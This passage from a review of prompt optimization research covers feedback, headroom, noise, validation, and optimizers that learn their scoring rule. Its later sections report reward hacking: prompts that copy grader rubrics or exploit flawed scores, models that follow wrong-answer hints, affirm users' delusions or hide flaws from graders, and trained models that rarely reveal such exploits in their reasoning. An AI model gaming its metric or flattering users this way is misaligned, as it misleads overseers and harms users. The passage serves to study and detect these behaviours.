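| Failures only | +33.7 | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| Successes and failures, balanced | +28.2 | +2.3 | +7.5 |
| No examples, but with a quick test of each rewrite on three examples | +12.3 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| No examples and no quick test | +6.8 | About 0 | +1.4 |

Showing failed answers to the model that rewrites the prompt made a large difference on LiveBench-Math. On the other benchmarks, rewriting the prompt without seeing failures and testing the results did just as well. Each figure comes from one search, so differences of a point or two mean little. The target model may also have had an unusual problem on LiveBench-Math, where it started at 34.0%. Answers that reached the length limit counted as failures, and a model that reads a few truncated answers can easily recommend shorter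 ones.

Feedback also seems to help when the starting prompt is misleading. *ESPO* tested optimizers on deliberately weak starting prompts. COPRO, which doesn't reflect on failures, averaged 50.9%, 20 points below GEPA. A method like DCPS might avoid the problem because it writes prompts from examples instead of revising the bad instruction.

The choice of failures matters less. *AdaGEPA* replaces one example in GEPA's minibatch with one chosen to be more informative. Over ten paired runs on a dialogue task, it scored 1.1 points higher than a version that chose the replacement at random.

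### Which edits go with higher scores

If optimizer models tend to add the same plausible advice everywhere, it matters whether that advice suits the task. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) compared the change in accuracy for edits with and without a given feature, using 2,095 consecutive pairs of prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2. They also looked for similar patterns in 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA.

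A raw comparison would be misleading, because an optimizer may add warnings mainly to prompts that are already doing badly. Gong and Wen therefore estimated the probability $e(X)$ that an edit would add the feature, given the earlier prompt's length, accuracy and other known properties $X$. They then weighted each edit by

$$w = \frac{P(\text{feature})}{e(X)} \ \text{ if it added the feature,} \qquad w = \frac{1 - P(\text{feature})}{1 - e(X)} \ \text{ if it did not.}$$

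If half of all edits add a warning, an added warning that was 80% likely gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.63$, and one that was 20% likely gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The unexpected cases count for more, which makes the two groups of starting prompts comparable. Four associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
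| Tells the model to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Adds directives such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Asks for a brief or simple answer | Logic | −8.3 points |

Gong and Wen stress that these are associations. An optimizer often makes several changes at once, and the weighting can't correct for properties that nobody measured. The maths result comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, and the maths tasks started at 97% accuracy, so almost any change could only lower it. The supporting evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper uses a prompt's word count as a proxy for redundant information, but on sequential tasks longer prompts were associated with larger gains, while redundant information was associated with smaller ones.

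Still, the results fit the other experiments in showing that advice can sound sensible on any task yet help on one and hurt on another. An optimizer that relies on its general knowledge therefore needs validation to tell which advice helps.

### When the failure could be in any of several steps

The studies by Melcer and colleagues and by Zhou and Cheng each optimized a single prompt. Textual feedback may matter most in a pipeline, where someone has to find the step that went wrong. Chen's results partly support this. On HotpotQA, six times as many rollouts brought DCPS within 1.3 points of GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, but didn't help with Qwen3-8B. However, DCPS beat GEPA on HoVer, which also takes several searches, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

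*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) tested the reply more directly. Its optimizer, ReAPO, is an agent that runs a pipeline, reads the traces and edits the prompts. One version had no access to individual results and received only the average score after each round. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimizer model, removing this access lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 68.5% to 39.3%, because the agent found no prompt better than the starting one. With GPT-5, accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 66.8%.

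Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already knew enough about this popular benchmark to write good prompts without reading any failures. They then tried GPT-5 on agents that do office work. On database queries, a common task, removing the traces lowered the score by less than a point. On scheduling meetings, the agent's score started at 51.4% and either rose to 71.1% with the traces or fell to 36.1% without them. They evaluated each prompt five times, which measures only the noise in the evaluation. Repeating the search might have produced a different prompt.

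A summary of the failures may help the optimizer less than the full traces. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimizes the code and prompts around a model, reached 41.0% on a synthetic text classification task when its optimizer model received only scores, 34.9% when it also received written summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. The paper attributes the gap to summaries hiding which of several calls failed. These figures are the best accuracies reached during the search, so luck may account for part of the gap.

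In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the prompts in a pipeline don't need to be optimized jointly. They wrote ten prompts for each of two modules and tested all 100 combinations on 30 examples, for three tasks and two models. The best prompt for one module never depended significantly on the other module's prompt, and choosing the two separately lowered the score by at most 3.3 points. But a developer who optimizes each module separately still has to know which one is causing the failures. The tested prompts also varied in strategy, tone and structure and were not written to fix a particular failure, such as a query that leaves out a director's name.

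### A wrong analogy and a working method

Another reply is that there is no reason to stop using feedback just because it doesn't behave like a gradient. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves described the gradient as a metaphor, and Melcer and colleagues agree that these methods usually produce a good prompt.

The analogy has, however, led developers to copy the rest of neural network training, including many small steps, repeated passes over the data and a separate model call for each link in the chain. In the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, one call mostly did as well as three, and accuracy on the training questions stopped rising after the first pass. In 2023, by contrast, OPRO's scores kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models changed a prompt gradually, while newer ones write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt. If so, a developer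 with a single prompt to improve would do better to use rollouts to compare several rewrites than to make a long series of updates.

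## When optimization gains nothing or learns the scoring rule

No optimizer can find a better prompt if none exists. Giummarra and colleagues use the term headroom for the improvement that better prompts could still bring:

$$H = s_{\max} - s_{\text{base}},$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the current score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score a developer could reach by changing only the text the model receives, with the weights, settings and scoring held fixed. Nobody can measure $s_{\max}$ directly. If a search finds a prompt that gains 5 points, the headroom was at least 5 points. If it finds nothing, there may be no headroom, or the search may have missed the better prompt.

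### What a prompt can repair

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) distinguish three causes of a low score: the model misunderstands the required format or a rule of the task, it lacks the necessary knowledge, or it runs out of output space. They argue that a prompt can fix only the first.

If module 2 loses credit for writing a full sentence instead of just "Coimbra", one line in the prompt fixes that. But if the pipeline had no search engine and the model had never learned where Valdoro was born, no general instruction would help. A prompt can supply some facts, as GEPA's did for the AMD chip, but only those the optimizer model had already learned or received in the feedback. Similarly, asking for brevity helps if the model is wordy, but not if the task needs more tokens than the limit allows.

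Fixing format problems can raise scores substantially. In *FAPO* (2026), new rules for the answering module of a HotpotQA pipeline raised exact matches on validation questions from 39.2% to 70.3%. The rules required short answers in a set format and an answer to every question. On another task, which matches descriptions of security flaws to a standard catalogue, the best prompt for one model was two lines long. For a second model, the phrase "standard NVD abstraction level" alone added 2.9 points. The phrase specified how specific a category to choose, a convention the model could not have guessed from the description.

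Better prompts also tend to help with tasks that involve searching. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* describes training a model to write prompts for a frozen agent. The prompts raised the agent's F1 score on HotpotQA by 11 points but barely helped with grade-school maths.

A low score alone is weak evidence that a prompt has room to improve. In the edits that Gong and Wen analysed, a prompt's distance from a perfect score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the gain from the next edit. When a model lacks the knowledge a task requires, replacing the model may help more than rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) reports that choosing a suitable model for each module, with the prompts unchanged, beat methods that optimize prompts.

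### Four kinds of optimizer on strong models

Yang and Li tested how much prompt optimization can still improve newer models, mainly with qwen3.8-flash and partly with gpt-6. They compared GEPA, ESPO and two structured searches. A structured search divides the prompt into fixed parts, such as the role, the constraints and the output format, and tries alternatives for each part. One version picks alternatives at random, and the other favours those suggested by a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

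They always measured the original and optimized prompts on the same day, because scores drifted between days. Repeated measurements of one prompt stayed within 0.7 points on the same day but moved by 2.8 points across days. These are the average scores for structured search with qwen3.8-flash on three business tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | Written by hand | Search from the original prompt | Search from a prompt altered by profile rules |
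|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 66.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 30.9 |
| Contract extraction | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 70.4 |
| Maths | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 77.7 |

Searching from the original prompt changed nothing. The search in the last column first applied rules derived from the model's profile, such as adding examples or stricter format instructions. Its scores collapsed to between 13% and 17% in three of five runs on financial analysis and one of three on contracts. The profile rules are the more likely cause, because both searches used the structured format but started from different prompts. Yang and Li instead call this search unconstrained and credit the structured format with preventing collapse elsewhere. GEPA didn't collapse, but its 0.2-point gain on financial analysis with this model is within the noise.

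Other experiments tested the limits of optimization. When Yang and Li capped the output at 150 tokens, the score fell to 15%, and none of six optimization methods raised it. On 90 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GEPA wrote detailed rules about chemical notation and physics approximations, yet every method got only two or three of the 30 test questions right. On GPQA Diamond, GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none. qwen3.8-flash already solved all 60 AIME problems, so optimization could not raise its score.

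The three business tasks had only 5 examples for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. If each test answer were simply right or wrong, a new prompt would have to fix six answers and break none, a gain of 30 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold in a paired test. Yang and Li's scores give partial credit, so their comparison is somewhat more sensitive. But the 0.7-point noise band measures only how repeatable a score is on the same 20 examples, not how the prompts would compare on others. The results are good evidence against large gains from these searches, but weak evidence against gains of a few points.

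### A coin flip, except on one task

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with smaller models. They tested six methods, including APE and OPRO but neither TextGrad nor GEPA, on four tasks that each take a single model call. Each run used 20 training questions and 100 test questions. With Claude Haiku, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the original prompt, which is why the paper's title mentions a "coin flip". With Amazon's Nova Lite, the average score was below the original prompt's for 14 of the 24 method-task pairs, above it for 7 and equal to it for 3.

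We would expect a rate near 50% if the new prompts were neither better nor worse on average and the scores differed only by noise. But the results varied by task. On one task, all six methods improved Claude Haiku's score, by up to 6.8 points. Assuming none of the 18 runs on that task scored below the original prompt, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to format, because the model could produce the output structure that scored well but didn't do so by default. They propose a ten-minute test for this before paying for an optimizer.

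Their other experiment, the grid of ten prompts for each of two modules, tested whether the modules' prompts interact. In the earlier example of Shapley values, module 1's new prompt added 10 points on its own and module 2's added 2, but together they added 16. Without interaction they would have added 12, so the interaction was worth 4 points. An analysis of variance compares the size of such deviations across the whole grid with the size of ordinary noise:

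$$F = \frac{\text{average squared deviation from adding up}}{\text{average squared noise}}.$$

If the prompts don't interact, $F$ is about 1. It was below 1 for every task and model, with p-values above 0.52. The test costs about $80. However, it pools all 81 independent deviations in a ten-by-ten grid, so it could miss a single pair of prompts that worked unusually well together.

### When scores can tell prompts apart

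Even if a better prompt exists, an optimizer can find it only if its higher score stands out from the noise. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, express this by splitting the variance of the measured scores into two parts. Suppose an optimizer tests $N$ prompts on one question, with $M$ answers per prompt, and prompt $n$ has a true success rate of $p_n$. The expected variance of the measured scores is

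$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,[\,p_n(1-p_n)\,]}{M} \;+\; \operatorname{mean}\,[\,(p_n-\bar p)^2\,],$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate and each mean covers all $N$ prompts. The first term comes from chance in the answers, and the second from real differences between the prompts. Take two prompts that succeed 55% and 45% of the time, with eight answers each. The first term is 0.0155 and the second is 0.0025, so chance contributes six times as much as the real difference. With 128 answers each, the first term falls to 0.001 and the better prompt becomes easier to identify. If the success rates were 80% and 20%, eight answers would be plenty.

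Gao and colleagues measured both terms using Qwen3-4B, with 16 prompts and 128 answers per question. On IFBench, where the model has to follow exact formatting rules, the prompts' scores differed much more than chance would explain. On AIME, most of the variation was chance. In line with this, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1% but barely changed the AIME-2025 score, which went from 47.0% to 46.9%. Training a prompt-writing model with reinforcement learning did about as well as GEPA on both.

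Adding training questions reduces the chance term but can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Either question alone shows a clear difference between the prompts, but both prompts average 50% across the two. Gao and colleagues found this kind of cancellation on AIME, whereas on IFBench a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with the others.

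The proposed remedy, p1, trains on the few questions that best separate the candidate prompts. Training on just two AIME-2024 problems produced a prompt that scored 54.0% on AIME-2025 and 62.2% on AIME-2026, 7 to 8 points above the original prompt. The new prompt encourages the model to think aloud and explore dead ends, whereas GEPA's prompt contained advice about a particular kind of geometry problem. But results depended heavily on the choice of questions, with AIME-2025 scores ranging from 45.0% to 54.0% across five subsets. With a smaller model, the best subset gained only 1.4 points, and on IFBench p1 did worse than training on all the questions.

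### From unstated rules to the grader's rubric

An optimizer fixes a format problem by inferring from failures what the metric rewards. In the same way, it can learn a rule that affects only the score, which then rises even if the answers are no more useful.

This happened in the one experiment where Yang and Li measured a large gain. They ran GEPA on financial analysis with gpt-6, and the feedback on each failure gave separate scores for each part of the grader's rubric. GEPA's final prompt included a section of style rules that reproduced parts of that rubric. The rules required the summary to follow one of two templates and warned that violations would score zero. Yang and Li then deleted that section and measured again:

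| Prompt | Score | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.39 | – |
| GEPA, first reported score | 89.14 | 18.75 |
| GEPA, as measured for the deletion test | 84.41 | 14.02 |
| GEPA without the copied rules | 80.92 | 10.53 |

The paper's headline gain of 14 points is based on the lower of GEPA's two scores. By that measure, the copied rules account for 3.5 points, a quarter of the gain, and Yang and Li attribute the rest to better instructions about the task. This split is uncertain because GEPA's two scores differ by 4.7 points, more than the effect of deleting the rules, and the test used only 20 examples.

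Whether the copied rules are cheating depends on why the rubric contains them. If the people who read the summaries need those two templates, GEPA found a real requirement that was missing from the original prompt. If the templates only make grading easier, the extra 3.5 points don't help those readers. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which one applies.

An optimizer can learn such rules without reading failures. Bootstrapping keeps any trace that passes, so lucky guesses and flawed reasoning can become demonstrations, as in the yes/no pipeline where only a third of the accepted traces were sound. A search that selects the highest-scoring prompt will also select one that exploits a weakness in the metric, if the candidates include such a prompt.

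In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found many smaller distortions when they optimized prompts to pass automatic checks. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" and banned words that the original request had allowed. These changes make a pass more likely but restrict the answer for no reason the user would recognize. A language model judge flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from PrefPO, a method that compares pairs of outputs. The gap between the methods is more reliable than either rate, because the judge also flagged 13% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, and no person checked its verdicts.

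Optimizers can also break rules that the metric leaves out. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), the prompt told the model to output a JSON object (a standard data format) and nothing else, but the optimizers were not scored on this rule. All three raised accuracy, and all three led the model to write out its reasoning before the object:

| | Original prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
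|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, limit of 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Reasoning before the object, same limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |
| No usable answer, limit of 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |

The reasoning probably helped with these multi-step questions. But it made the outputs much longer, so a product with a 200-token limit would have lost nearly half the answers from MIPROv2's prompt. Outputs from the original prompt also often broke the rule, usually by wrapping the object in a code block, which ordinary software can remove.

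### What a reviewer can find by reading

A developer can at least read an optimized prompt. If training the weights teaches a model the same exploit, a reviewer can examine only the model's outputs and any reasoning it writes down.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared the two situations. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the intended task. They built three tasks with flawed scoring and optimized Qwen3-30B-A3B on each, either with GEPA or with reinforcement learning:

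- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the score rewarded agreeing with users who trusted AI but giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
- In a word puzzle, the user asked the model to criticize its own solution, but the grader marked solutions down when the model admitted flaws.

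A second language model then looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's prompt or in the reasoning of the model trained by reinforcement learning. When the exploit was frequent, GEPA's prompts described it more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did on all three tasks. In the word puzzle, the trained models almost never mentioned it. Most GEPA runs included an explicit instruction for the optimizer model to look for exploits, because it otherwise tended not to write them down. Without that instruction, GEPA seldom found the exploits in the second and third tasks, but its prompts still described them more often than the trained models' reasoning did.

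Deleting the offending instructions also works, at least partly, and there is no comparable way to delete a single behavior from a model's weights. In the word puzzle, deleting them cut the share of answers with the exploit from 47% to 25% and raised the score for what the user had asked for from 0.39 to 0.49.

Reading a prompt may not reveal an exploit, because a prompt can encourage one without describing it. One prompt described the model as "designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another contained scientific jargon, which the model used to support users' delusions. A prompt also doesn't need to mention a habit the model already has. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticized itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism.

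The reviewer also needs to know the task. When the language model that edited the word-puzzle prompts had only a general definition of reward hacking, it didn't know that every user had asked for a critique. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", and the exploit rate fell only to 43%. Long prompts are harder to review because many of their instructions do nothing. Biddulph and Carroll could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping the description of the exploit and at least 95% of the score.

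All three exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A trained model might have to reason in writing to carry out a complicated exploit, and that reasoning could then reveal the exploit as clearly as a prompt would.

### Checks before using an optimized prompt

The developer should keep the original prompt among the candidates and measure it at the same time as the new ones. Yang and Li ran an identical prompt on GPQA twice within 48 hours, and its score fell from 87% to 65%, apparently because the provider had changed something. A developer who had run an optimizer between those measurements would have blamed it for the drop. The selection rule doesn't need to favor the original, though. Over 77 comparisons, picking the prompt with the highest validation score did best 47 times, and a more cautious rule that often fell back on the original did best 37 times.

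The final comparison needs test examples that were not used in the search, since validation scores can be far too high. It also needs enough examples to detect an improvement. With 200 examples, a prompt that fixes 15 failures and breaks 5 earlier successes gains 5 points, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.04. With 20 examples, the same rates would produce one or two fixes and perhaps one new failure, too few changes to show that the prompt is better.

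The developer should also repeat the whole search, because a second run may produce a different prompt. GEPA's results on HotpotQA varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With that much variation, the average of three runs still has a standard error of 2.3 points. *MAGE* recommends judging optimizers on stability as well as best score.

None of these checks catches a prompt that exploits the scoring rule, because the test set uses the same rule. Catching one requires a second metric that is kept out of the search, since an optimizer can learn to exploit any metric it uses to select prompts. For the film pipeline, the second metric could check whether the answer appears in a retrieved passage. For the JSON task, it could count outputs that break the format. In the word puzzle, Biddulph and Carroll removed the model's commentary before grading the solution, so that confident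 remarks could not influence the grader.
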